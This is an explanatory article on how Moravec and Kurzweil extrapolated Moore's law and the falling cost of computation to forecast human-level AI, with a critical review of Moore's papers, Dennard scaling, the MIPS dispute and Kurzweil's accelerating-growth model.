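# Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolation of Moore's law to human-level AI

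## What Moore's law says, and the steps from it to a forecast of human-level AI

Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can do the range of intellectual work a person can. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil both tried to forecast its arrival from the falling cost of computation. They plotted how much computing a fixed sum of money had bought in past decades, extended the trend, and looked for the year when a cheap computer would do as many operations per second as, by their estimates, a human brain does. Around the turn of the century, both men put that year in the 2020s, at least for the hardware.

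People usually call this forecast of human-level AI an extrapolation of Moore's law. Markoff (2016) wrote in The New York Times that the idea of the singularity, a coming burst of technological change too fast for people to follow, rests on it. The law itself is much narrower. Gordon Moore was a chemist who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian electronics company, and later co-founded the chipmaker Intel. In 1965 he forecast how many parts manufacturers would find it economical to put on a single chip. His forecast was about manufacturing cost and covered ten years.

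A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period of time, whereas linear growth adds the same amount each period. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in growth over long periods. In twenty years, a quantity that doubles every year grows about a millionfold, while one that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold.

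### Chips and components

In the 1950s engineers built most circuits by wiring separate parts together by hand. The main parts were transistors, which switch or amplify a current; resistors, which limit it; capacitors, which store charge; and diodes, which let current through in only one direction. In an integrated circuit, or chip, the manufacturer makes all the components together on one piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Moore used "component" to mean any single transistor, resistor, capacitor or diode on the chip.

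Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, tells the early history in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. In 1959 Jean Hoerni of Fairchild invented the planar transistor, which lies flat in the surface of the silicon, so engineers could run metal wiring across the top. Fairchild announced its first silicon chip, with four transistors, in 1961, and by 1965 it was preparing to release one with about 64 components. Many early chips held more resistors than transistors, so counting only transistors would have missed much of what was on them.

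Few customers wanted chips at first, because a chip cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts. The buyers were mostly the US military and NASA. Critics also argued that almost no chips would work, but Mack explains that they wrongly treated transistor failures as independent. Only 10 to 20 percent of the transistors that factories made worked. If eight transistors each had an independent 20 percent chance of working, the chance that all eight worked would be less than three in a million. A flaw covers a particular area of the silicon, so it can ruin two neighbouring transistors at once. Eight transistors packed closely together therefore had far better odds of all working than the critics calculated.

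### The 1965 forecast

The trade magazine *Electronics* asked Moore what the next ten years would bring, and he answered in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) with an argument about the cost of each component. A simple chip needs about the same piece of silicon and the same package whether it holds five components or ten, so the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of components. Past some point, though, adding more components makes more of the chips fail, and the cost of the failed chips adds to the cost of the working ones.

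Suppose a chip costs $10 to make. With 10 components on it, each component costs $1. With 50 components, if nearly all the chips still work, each component costs about 20 cents. With 100 components, if only one chip in three works, each good chip costs $30 and each component costs 30 cents. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some number between 10 and 100. Moore estimated that in 1965 the cheapest number was about 50 components per chip. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965.

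The number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years. He therefore predicted 65,000 components per chip by 1975. This figure comes from the line on his graph, which starts with the planar transistor of 1959 as a single component. Six yearly doublings bring the count to 64 in 1965, and sixteen bring it to 65,536 in 1975. Ten doublings from the starting point of 50 would give only 51,200.

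The data behind the line were thin. According to Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew it through five points. One was the original planar transistor, which was not a chip. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, describes another as a device with about sixty components that Fairchild had in its laboratory but had not yet put on sale. In an interview with Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, he called the projection "a wild extrapolation". He had told Gibbs (1997), in *Gordon E. Moore*, that precision hardly mattered to his argument, because he wanted to convey that chips would make electronics cheap.

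In the 1965 paper, Moore also argued that engineers could build a chip with 65,000 components, and this argument gave better grounds for believing the forecast than his line through five points did. With the manufacturing tolerances of the day, engineers could place transistors two thousandths of an inch apart, which allows 500 to the inch and a quarter of a million to the square inch. So 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and silicon wafers (the thin round slices from which manufacturers cut chips) were already an inch or more across. He argued that heat would not stop the chip from working, because a flat circuit has a cooling surface close to every component. He also saw no physical barrier to making nearly all chips work, only engineering that nobody had yet had a reason to pay for.

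Others in the industry were also making forecasts. Moore recalled a 1964 panel at which Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates (small switching circuits) a year about a decade later. Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on one wafer, and Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted a cost of $10 per finished wafer. Together, these forecasts implied that the whole industry's yearly output would cost $30,000 to make. At the time, Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles was ridiculous. Knowles turned out to be right about the technology, while Haggerty had greatly underestimated demand for gates.

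### The 1975 revision

Ten years later, Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, within a factor of two of a forecast of thousandfold growth. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, analyzed where the growth had come from and whether it could continue. He again started from the planar transistor and counted sixteen doublings in sixteen years, a factor of about 65,000.

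Part of the increase came from bigger chips, the largest of which had grown about 20 times in area. Another part came from finer lines, which narrowed from about 25 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on the first chips of 1961 to 5 on the 1975 chip. Lines five times finer make room for about 25 times as many components in the same area, because each component shrinks in both length and width. Moore's fitted trend, which averaged the width of the lines and the gaps between them and covered the full sixteen years, gave a factor of 32.

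Twenty times 32 is 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 to explain. Moore attributed this to "circuit and device" advances, or cleverness, which let engineers waste less of the chip on wiring and on the barriers that isolate components, and shrink the components towards the smallest size that the lines allowed. He calculated this contribution by dividing out the other two factors and did not measure it directly.

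| Source of growth, 1959 to 1975 | Factor | Equivalent doublings | Moore's expectation in 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip area | about 20 | 4.3 | Same pace for several more years |
| Finer lines and gaps | about 32 | 5.0 | Same pace in the near future |
| Design ingenuity | about 100 | 6.7 | At most another factor of four |
| All together | about 65,000 | 16.0 | A doubling every two years by about 1980 |

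Moore thought chip area could keep growing because the defects that spoil large chips were not fundamental and manufacturers could pay to reduce them. He thought lines could get finer because they were still far from the scale of atoms. But he expected ingenuity to contribute at most another factor of four, or two more doublings, because the newest chip on his graph had hardly any empty silicon left to reclaim. That chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a memory that moves packets of electric charge along a row of tightly spaced electrodes and needs no contacts inside the array.

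The new doubling time follows from the table. Area and line width together had supplied 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore later explained that he had simplified by counting ingenuity as half of the total, which left eight of the sixteen doublings, or one every two years. Even at that pace, he expected chips with several million components within ten years.

Moore's predicted rate was about right, but the slowdown came earlier than he expected. He knew that Intel had several larger CCD memories on the way, so he allowed five more years of yearly doubling. But stray alpha particles from the packaging material wiped out stored bits, and Intel gave up on CCD memories after a single product. The slowdown began at once, in 1975. Moore said of his forecast in 2006, "I knew too much." Mack writes that from then on, logic chips such as microprocessors kept to a doubling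 time of about two years, while memory chips, which are simpler to design, doubled faster.

The 1975 talk also contained an extrapolation that failed. Moore remarked that wafers had been growing about as fast as the chips and would presumably continue. A colleague at Intel extended that trend to the year 2000 and got a wafer 57 inches across. When Moore told the story, the industry was using wafers of 300 millimetres, or about 12 inches. The trend had fit well for sixteen years, but that fit gave no indication of where the growth would stop.

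### What Moore left unpredicted

Moore did not give a rate at which computers would become faster in either paper. In 1965 he wrote that chips would make computers more powerful, that machines like those of the day would cost less and return results sooner, and that people would have home computers, "or at least terminals connected to a central computer". He predicted that the cost of a component would fall tenfold by 1970. He also expected more speed, because smaller components can run faster for the same power per unit of area. By 1975 he reported that the cost of an electronic function had fallen several thousandfold and that system performance had improved dramatically. But twice as many components do not automatically yield twice as much computation per second, since the result also depends on how fast the components switch and how designers use them.

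Moore made no claim about technology in general either, and his 1965 paper contains an argument against one. He expected much less change in linear circuits, the kind that amplify radio and sound signals, because they need large capacitors and inductors. Those parts store energy in a volume, and a flat chip has little volume. Other people later began applying his name to almost any exponential trend.

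Neither paper discusses machine intelligence. In another part of the 1997 interview with Gibbs, Moore bet that people would be able to hold a conversation with a computer, probably within 20 years and certainly within 50. He agreed that this was "more of a software problem" than a hardware one, but added that very capable hardware opens up other ways of solving it, as it had in chess. Future Timeline (2023) quotes a 2008 interview in which he called himself a sceptic about the singularity and thought nothing of the kind likely for a long time, though he admitted that he did not know why he felt that way. The authority of Moore's forecast therefore does not extend to Moravec's and Kurzweil's, although he had no worked-out objection to theirs.

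### From observation to target

The name "Moore's law" came from Carver Mead, a computer scientist, and Moore took some twenty years to get used to it. He told Courtland that the law was only an observation and a projection, not a law "in any real respect". No physical principle requires the number of components per chip to double on any schedule.

The doubling stayed regular largely because companies aimed for it. In Moore's account, a firm that falls behind the leading manufacturing process fits fewer components on the same silicon, so its chips cost more and perform worse, and no firm can survive that for long. At first the industry introduced a new process about every three years without planning to. Once firms noticed the pattern, each tried to get ahead of the others, and the interval shrank to two years. The American trade association wrote the pace into a formal roadmap. The effort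 was expensive. In 1997 Moore put research and development spending for the year at about $2.5 billion for Intel and $20 to $30 billion for the whole industry.

Mack concludes that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable and calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, finds praise for it as a stable guide for companies "curiously out of place" given its record, which includes Moore's own revision after ten years.

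A rich industry treats Moore's law as a target, which is a better reason to expect a few more doublings than a line through five data points. But this gives little reason to expect the same regularity in a quantity that nobody manages to a schedule, or once the next doubling no longer pays for itself.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the steps of the forecast

Moravec came to the subject through robot vision, first as a student of the AI pioneer John McCarthy and later at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls reaching the opposite view in the early 1970s, when the laboratory's mainframe could not handle even simple stereo vision in real time. He also recalls drawing his first chart of falling transistor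 prices in 1974. In his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he estimated that human-level AI needed a million times more computing power and thought that electronics could close the gap in ten years.

Kurzweil is an American inventor whose work includes speech recognition. He explained in 2002 that he began to model trends because an invention has to make sense in the world that exists when it is finished, which may differ a good deal from the world when work on it began. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil treats Moore's law as the fifth in a series of technologies that made computing cheaper, and the whole series as one case of a general law of accelerating progress.

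Both men's standard for human-level AI included more than office work. Kurzweil counted musical and artistic ability, moving about physically, and responding properly to emotion as parts of human-level intelligence. Moravec wanted robots that could match people in locomotion, hand-eye coordination and conversation.

Their method can be shown on a chart. The horizontal axis shows years, and the vertical axis shows the computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, on a scale where each equal step up means ten times as much. Steady exponential growth appears on this scale as a straight rising line. A level line marks the brain estimate, the computation per second needed to do what a human brain does. The crossing date is the year in which the two lines meet. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves that date by only a few years if the rising line is steep. If the rising line flattens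 before it reaches the level line, the same error can move the date by decades, and the lines may never meet.

To get from old price lists to a date for human-level AI, a forecaster has to take these steps:

1. Choose a quantity to follow. Moore counted components on a chip. Moravec and Kurzweil followed computation per second for a fixed sum.
2. Collect past values, draw the trend through them and read off the doubling time.
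3. Decide whether the trend will last. It may reflect something general about technology, or it may depend on one way of building computers that will run into a limit.
4. Estimate how much computation per second the work of a human brain requires.
5. Set a budget, because a machine that costs millions will reach the brain estimate years before one that costs a thousand dollars.
6. Calculate the crossing date.
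7. Allow for software. A fast enough computer with nothing suitable to run on it is not intelligent, so the forecaster needs some account of where the programs will come from and how long they will take.
8. Compare the forecast with what has happened since.

Moore's work bears on the second and third items in this list. The growing number of components on a chip is a large part of why computing became cheaper from the 1960s onwards, and his 1975 paper is a good example of how to examine whether such growth can continue. The brain estimate, the budget and the treatment of software come from Moravec and Kurzweil. So does the premise that justifies the extrapolation, that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power" (Moravec, 1998, *Power and Presence*). Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, defends this premise with the history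 of AI. By his account, researchers made little progress during thirty years of working on computers of about the same modest speed, but when they got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

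## Choosing what to extrapolate: components, speed or computation per dollar

A forecaster can extrapolate the number of components on a chip, the speed of a computer, or the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys. All three grew exponentially for about forty years, but at different rates, although people often spoke of them as one trend, Moore's law. A forecast of human-level AI spans so many doublings that the choice of measure can change the predicted date by decades.

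In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Moravec supposed that a researcher's workstation runs at 100 MIPS and that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is an elementary command such as adding two numbers. The workstation is too slow by a factor of a million, which is twenty doublings. The gap closes in 20 years if speed doubles every year, 30 years if it doubles every 18 months, and 40 years if it doubles every two years. All three doubling times have been called Moore's law.

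### Where the 18 months came from

Moore gave only two doubling times, one year in 1965 and two years in 1975. "I never said 18 months," he told Gibbs in September 1997. At an Intel conference that month, the host joked that Moore had settled on 18 months after catching 18 fish, as recorded at the start of Moore's *Keynote Transcript* (1997).

The 18-month figure probably came from Dave House, who spent 22 years at Intel. At a museum event for the law's fortieth anniversary, transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005), House said that a doubling of transistors every two years was of little use in selling microprocessors. But it allowed their performance to double about every 18 months, and Intel used that number in its marketing. The number was especially useful in the "RISC and CISC wars", a contest between processors with simple instructions and processors with complex ones. People then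 mixed up the two figures and told Intel that transistors doubled every 18 months. House said he had always called his version a corollary of Moore's law. Moore agreed that House deserved the credit, and said much the same to Engineer Live (2005).

Tom Halfhill had offered a less flattering explanation in Microprocessor Report (2004). He wrote that when people could not make either of Moore's doubling times, 12 or 24 months, fit the data, they chose the midpoint. House's story is first-hand, and it explains why people so often cite the 18-month figure as a doubling time for performance.

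Halfhill also checked how well each version predicted the number of transistors on a chip. Starting from 50 in 1965, a doubling every year gives 27.4 trillion by 2004, every 18 months gives 3.3 billion, and every two years gives 37 million. Intel's Pentium 4 of that year had 125 million, and its largest server processor had 592 million. A doubling every 18 months was therefore too fast for components, though it might still fit performance. Moore put the actual doubling time since 1975 at about 21 months.

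The version of Moore's law about computer performance spread anyway. Gibbs opened his questions to Moore by describing the law as computer power doubling each year. eWeek's *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing*, a report on one of Moore's public appearances, described it as processing power doubling every 18 months.

Moore did little to stop people from broadening the meaning of his law. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he wrote that the name had come to cover "almost anything related to the semiconductor industry" that forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and that he hesitated to review its origins because doing so might restrict its definition. At the 2005 event, someone asked him about futurists who applied the law to genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. He said he was amazed at how many contexts people used it in and was "happy to take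 credit for all of them". When asked whether the extension was valid, he declined to comment, saying "I haven't made the plots myself."

### Why smaller transistors were faster

House's corollary had a physical basis in Dennard scaling, a method of shrinking transistors without making the chip run hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked it out in 1974.

A transistor on a modern chip works as a switch. A thin insulating layer separates its gate from the silicon underneath, and a voltage on the gate lets current flow through that silicon. To turn the transistor on, the circuit has to charge the gate, which takes time and energy. The energy is proportional to the gate's capacitance (the charge it takes per volt) times the square of the voltage.

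Suppose engineers reduce the voltage and every dimension of the transistor, including the thickness of the insulator, to 0.7 of their old values.

1. Each transistor takes up 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its old area, so twice as many fit on the same chip.
2. The capacitance falls to 0.7, because the gate has half the area but the insulator is thinner.
3. The energy for each switching falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.35.
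4. The transistor switches in 0.7 of the old time, so it can switch 1.4 times as often.
5. Each transistor therefore uses 0.35 × 1.4, or about half, of its old power.
6. Twice as many transistors at half the power each give off the same heat per unit of area as before.

The new chip has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, so it can do 2.8 times as much switching per second for the same power. Moore liked to call this an exception to Murphy's law (whatever can go wrong will) because with smaller parts "everything gets better simultaneously". A writer for EEJournal admits that many articles credit Moore's law with gains in speed and power that come from Dennard scaling.

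### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor's clock is a regular signal that triggers each step its circuits take. Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, trace clock speeds from about 5 megahertz (million ticks per second) in the IBM PC of 1981 to about 2,000 in 2000, a doubling roughly every 2.2 years. Speeds then levelled off at about 3,500 megahertz. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have passed three million megahertz by 2024, but processors still run at a few thousand.

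Lowering the voltage became a problem because transistors leak a little current even when switched off. To keep switching quickly at a lower voltage, a transistor must also turn on at a lower voltage, which makes it leak more when off. Thinner insulation also increased the leakage. Moore said that the insulating layer in Intel's chips of the mid-2000s was only a couple of molecules thick and that electrons tunnelled through it.

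*Getting Gigascale Chips* (ACM Queue, 2003) put leakage at close to half of a chip's total power, beyond which lowering the voltage further made no sense. Horowitz (2014) found that chips running at peak performance still needed about 0.9 to 1.1 volts.

With the voltage fixed, each shrink reduces the energy per switching only to 0.7 of its previous value, in line with the capacitance. If the transistor switches 1.4 times as often, it uses as much power as before in half the area, so the chip gives off twice as much heat per square millimetre. Even if engineers keep the clock speed the same, heat per unit of area rises by 40 percent with each shrink.

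Moore recalled that an Intel colleague plotted the projected heat per unit of area of chips. It passed that of a nuclear reactor and, a few years later, reached that of the sun's surface. The plot helped persuade Intel to change course. insideHPC quotes a keynote speaker who said performance per watt improved by a factor of 2.8 per generation while voltages were falling, and by about 1.3 afterwards. Both figures are close to what the arithmetic gives. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that power consumption now limited the growth of computing performance.

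Meanwhile, the number of components on a chip kept growing, and designers used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Intel and AMD began selling two-core desktop processors in 2005, and by 2024 AMD was selling a server processor with 192 cores. Halfhill pointed out that Moore had never forecast clock speeds, although many commentators took the end of their rise for the end of Moore's law.

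### What extra cores can and cannot do

A faster clock speeds up every program, but extra cores help only with work that programmers can divide among them. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, worked out the limit in 1967. Suppose a job takes one core 100 minutes, and 10 of those minutes are steps that must run in order. Ten cores can finish the other 90 minutes of work in 9 minutes, so the job takes 19 minutes, about 5 times as fast. With a hundred cores it takes 10.9 minutes, about 9 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than 10 times as fast, because the 10 sequential minutes remain.

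Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson observed that people with more cores often take on more data instead. If each of a hundred cores spends 90 minutes on its share of a much larger data set, and the sequential part still takes 10 minutes, the machine finishes in 100 minutes a job that would take one core about 9,000. This matters a good deal for AI because today's models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, and thousands of small processors can share that work.

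In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel computers, and tried to run a robot-mapping program on a machine with 4,096 small processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two separate grids of data, and the processors lost so much time passing data to one another that in half a dozen attempts he never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation ran at 20 MIPS, so two workstations would have done the same job more cheaply. A forecast based on the number of processors would have greatly overestimated the machine's speed on this program.

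### Chips, whole systems and adoption

Denning and Lewis use "Moore's law" only for components and argue that exponential growth in computing has depended on growth at three levels. Chips have to improve, and so do the systems built around them, because a fast processor sits idle if memory or cooling cannot keep up. People also have to adopt the results, since sales pay for the next generation. If any level grows more slowly, it holds back the others.

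Growth can differ a lot between levels. In the data that Denning and Lewis present, the fastest computers gained a factor of about a trillion between 1965 and 2015. Components per chip grew much less. Nine doublings by 1975 and one every two years after that would give a factor of about 500 million. The remaining factor of roughly 2,000 must come from other sources, such as faster clocks and machines with many more chips. More chips cost more money, so the speed of record-breaking computers partly reflects their owners' budgets. For computers in general, Denning and Lewis cite the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who found a doubling time of 1.57 years (about 19 months, close to House's figure) between 1946 and 2009, both for computation per machine and for computation per unit of electricity.

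Adoption follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Each user of a new product wins over others, so the number of users grows exponentially at first, but eventually few people are left to convert. Denning and Lewis expect companies to escape this by moving to a new technology whenever the old one levels off, and they predict many more decades of exponential growth. Moore was more cautious in his 1995 paper. He extended the industry's sales trend and found that semiconductors would make up 1 percent of world output by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and all of it by the middle of the 21st century. He concluded that sales growth had to slow, and he expected finance to determine the pace of progress from then on.

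### Kurzweil's quadrupling and his choice of measure

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that chipmakers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. He added that the circuits also ran twice as fast because the electrons had a shorter distance to travel, for "an overall quadrupling of computational power".

This overstates the gain in speed. Under Dennard scaling, shrinking transistors enough to fit twice as many on a chip makes each one about 1.4 times as fast. Part of the historical growth in components also came from making chips larger, which does not shorten the electrons' path.

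In 1999 Borkar, an engineer at Intel, plotted the clock speeds of processors and found that they had doubled with each generation of technology, although shrinking the transistors alone should have raised them by only 43 percent. Designers had achieved much of the extra gain by fitting fewer switching delays into each clock cycle. Processors therefore did less work per cycle, so doubling the clock speed did not double the computation.

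The other factor in Kurzweil's multiplication, the number of transistors, has a similar flaw. By a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a single processor's performance rises with the square root of its number of transistors, so doubling them adds about 40 percent. With transistors that are also 1.4 times as fast, performance roughly doubles each generation.

| Basis for the doubling time | Growth in two years | Doubling time | Time to grow a millionfold |
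|---|---|---|---|
| Components, Moore's 1975 forecast | 2 times | 24 months | 40 years |
| Processor performance, House | 2.5 times | 18 months | 30 years |
| Total switching under ideal Dennard scaling, one shrink every two years | 2.8 times | 16 months | 27 years |
| Kurzweil's quadrupling | 4 times | 12 months | 20 years |

Kurzweil tracked computational speed per unit of cost, so his forecast does not depend on this multiplication. He considered the number of transistors too narrow a measure and preferred one that reflects "many levels of 'cleverness'" in the design of computers. His examples include pipelining, in which a processor starts on one instruction before it has finished the last, and caches, small fast memories that hold the data a processor is likely to need next. Speed per unit of cost includes the benefit of such inventions, which a transistor count misses. It also applies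 to machines built before chips existed, which Kurzweil had to include because his trend covers the whole twentieth century.

### The dispute over MIPS

Measuring computation per dollar requires a unit of computation. Moravec chose MIPS, and Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected in the 1998 commentary that the count depends heavily on the test program and the type of processor. One complex instruction can do the work of several simple ones, so a machine with simple instructions may run more of them per second without getting more done. Sandberg thought MIPS probably worked well for comparing similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that it meant much for very different machines.

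Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as a convenient common notation. For recent machines, he used scores from standard test suites that exercise calculation, memory and caches together, instead of counting instructions, and converted them to MIPS at fixed rates. One point on the 1992 version of the SPEC suite counted as 1 MIPS, and one point on the 1995 version as 40. He said the suites usually agreed to within a factor of two.

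Moravec's reply is a good one for the computers of the 1990s, because an error of a factor of two is one doubling, which moves a forecast by a year or two. Sandberg himself accepted that there was no better measure and that the problem would matter less in estimates accurate only to the nearest factor of ten. But the reply does not cover the harder comparisons with machines from the 1940s, on which nobody ran the SPEC suite, and with brains, which cannot run it.

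### What suits a forecast of AI

Components per chip are easy to count, the record is long, and the chip industry has planned around the trend. But the count doesn't measure speed or price. Many of the transistors on a large processor only store data, and since about 2005 most of the additional ones have helped only with work that can be split into parts and run in parallel. A long-range forecast of clock speed made in 2000 by extrapolating the trend would have been far too high, because clock speeds rose much more slowly after the mid-2000s.

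The speed of the largest computers shows when enough hardware for human-level AI could first exist anywhere, but AI researchers may not have access to it. The economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to any of them. Moravec answered that AI researchers had never had the money for a supercomputer, and that the few supercomputers mostly went to weapons laboratories and codebreakers. He estimated that taking the equipment of 99 percent of AI laboratories and giving it to the remaining 1 percent would put those laboratories about seven years ahead.

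Computation per dollar fits Moravec's and Kurzweil's purpose best, because it measures what a researcher with a fixed budget can use, and its trend can continue when the technology changes. But it leaves out the size of the budget. If developers spend more every year, their total computation grows faster than computation per dollar, so a forecaster has to predict spending separately.

It also matters which operations the forecaster counts. Włodzisław Duch, another commentator on Moravec's paper, recalled Japan's Fifth Generation project, which advertised its machines' speed in logical inferences per second and produced little. Moravec reasonably used figures for general-purpose computers, because special hardware had usually been overtaken by the time anyone had learned to program it. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, objected that IBM's Deep Blue had combined ordinary processors with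 special chess chips to reach, by Moravec's own estimate, about 3 million MIPS at chess. Moravec granted that special hardware was sometimes worthwhile and named the graphics chips then appearing in personal computers as a strong example, "if not AI". Descendants of those chips now do much of the world's AI computation, so a trend line drawn only through general-purpose processors would omit the hardware most important to AI.

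## Drawing the trend line across a century of computing machines

Computation per dollar can be measured for machines older than the chip. Businesses bought calculating machines in the nineteenth century, and anyone who knows a machine's price and speed can plot it on the same chart as a modern computer. Moravec and Kurzweil both did this for the twentieth century, and on both charts computation got cheaper at an increasing rate.

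On Kurzweil's curve, computation per dollar doubled about every 2.1 years on average over the twentieth century. At that rate, it would have grown about 5,500-fold between 2000 and 2026. The curve instead rises about 44-million-fold over those years because its doubling time keeps shrinking.

### Moravec's prices and his 150 machines

*The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) lists prices from magazines and technical books. A transistor cost $100 in 1951, $10 in 1957 and $1 in 1960. By 1965 a transistor on a chip cost 8 cents, and by 1976 each transistor in a $5 pocket calculator cost about a twentieth of a cent. A small computer cost $100,000 in 1962, $10,000 in 1968 and $1,000 in 1974.

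From such figures he concluded that the price of an electronic function, counting gains in speed and reliability, had fallen tenfold every five years, or by half every 18 months. The transistor prices alone fell 200,000-fold in 25 years, which is slightly faster even without counting speed. But the list mixes different products, such as a transistor sold singly in 1951 and one transistor's share of a calculator.

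Moravec expected the price of computing to start falling faster. He had noticed that once a product becomes cheap enough for a mass market, competition and large-scale production can cut its price a hundredfold in five years. This had happened with transistor radios and was happening with calculators, and he thought processors would be next. He therefore forecast that computing would become 100 times cheaper in the next five years and another 10 times cheaper in the five after that, a thousandfold gain by 1986. The doubling times he published in 1998 imply a gain of only about 64-fold over that decade.

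For his 1998 chart, Moravec plotted how many MIPS $1,000 bought in 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. By 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators were a thousand times faster than hand calculation. Between 1940 and 1980, the computation available at a given cost grew a millionfold. That means it doubled every four years before 1940 and every two years from then until 1980. Moravec put the doubling time at 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s, and he saw hints in the graph that it would shorten further.

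The chart corrects for inflation, but the data list linked from Moravec's *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT* gives the original prices, so anyone who redraws the chart from that list has to adjust them. American consumer prices rose nearly twentyfold over the period, so without the adjustment the oldest machines would look about four doublings better than they were.

### Kurzweil's 49 machines and five paradigms

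Kurzweil plotted calculations per second (cps) per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 well-known calculators and computers. He expected a straight line on a logarithmic scale but found a curve that bent upwards. Computation per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001 it was doubling every year.

Kurzweil divided the machines into five paradigms, his word for ways of building computers, and listed them in order in a text on Edge. The dates in the table are those of machines in a larger set that the economist William Nordhaus later assembled in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007).

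| Kurzweil's paradigm | His example | Nordhaus's dates for the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | Machines for the 1890 US census | 1902 to 1950 |
| Relays (switches moved by electromagnets) | The "Robinson" codebreaking machine | 1939 to 1944 |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer that predicted Eisenhower's election on CBS | 1942 to 1961 |
| Separate transistors | Computers for the first space launches | 1956 to 1979 |
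| Integrated circuits | Personal computers | 1971 onwards (microprocessors) |

Kurzweil held that each paradigm follows an S-curve, and that a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit. The dates for relays and vacuum tubes fit this poorly. Nordhaus's relay machines span only five years, and tube machines appear three years after the first relay machine. Engineers had barely begun to explore what relays could do when the much faster tubes arrived. Kurzweil has the order of the paradigms right, but it does not follow that each new technology arrived because the previous one had reached its limit.

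Computation was getting cheaper for decades before anyone made a chip. This supports Kurzweil's point that the end of Moore's law would not by itself prove that the longer trend must end.

### A model of accelerating growth

Kurzweil offered a model to explain why the growth should speed up. It has two main variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The simplest version makes two assumptions:

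1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW.
2. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. So dW/dt = bV.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. When knowledge doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so it follows ordinary exponential growth, W = W₀e^(kt), where k = ab and W₀ is the initial knowledge. Computing power grows in the same way, with a fixed doubling time of about 0.69/k years. Kurzweil wrote the model with knowledge starting at zero, where it would stay forever, so the model needs some initial knowledge to produce growth.

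Kurzweil considered the first assumption conservative, since separate inventions often multiply each other's benefits. Some evidence also supports the second. Moravec reported that workstations replaced drafting boards in chip and computer design during the 1980s, and that the time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months.

The simple model cannot produce a shrinking doubling time, so Kurzweil added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially too. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to spending times computing power:

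dW/dt = kN(t)W, with N(t) = N₀e^(gt)

The growth rate of knowledge at any moment is kN(t). Whenever spending doubles, the growth rate doubles and the doubling time halves. The solution is

W = W₀ exp[(kN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Kurzweil's essay gives a different solution, (b^(ct))^(dt). Raising a power to another power multiplies the exponents, so this expression equals b^(cd·t²). Its exponent grows like the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, while the exponent of a double exponential grows like 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The printed formula's growth therefore speeds up, but it eventually falls further and further behind a true double exponential. The mistake does not affect Kurzweil's dates, which come from a separate double exponential curve that he fitted to the machines.

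The model has a more serious problem with spending. On the fitted curve, the growth rate of computing power rises by a factor of 3.4 per century. Since the model makes that growth rate proportional to spending, spending on computation should also have risen 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2 percent a year, but it rose far faster. Nordhaus estimates that manufacturers made about 120,000 calculating machines between 1901 and 1910 and 780,000 in the following decade, a 6.5-fold increase. If spending rose in step with output, then under the model the doubling time should have fallen from nearly four years to about seven months by the 1910s, which did not happen.

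A modified model could avoid this by assuming that extra spending produces much less than proportional progress. For example, engineers working at the same time may duplicate each other's efforts or have to wait for the same discovery. But the amount of acceleration would then depend on how quickly the returns to spending diminish, which Kurzweil's assumptions do not determine. His model explains why growth might speed up, but it does not independently support the particular rate of acceleration in his curve.

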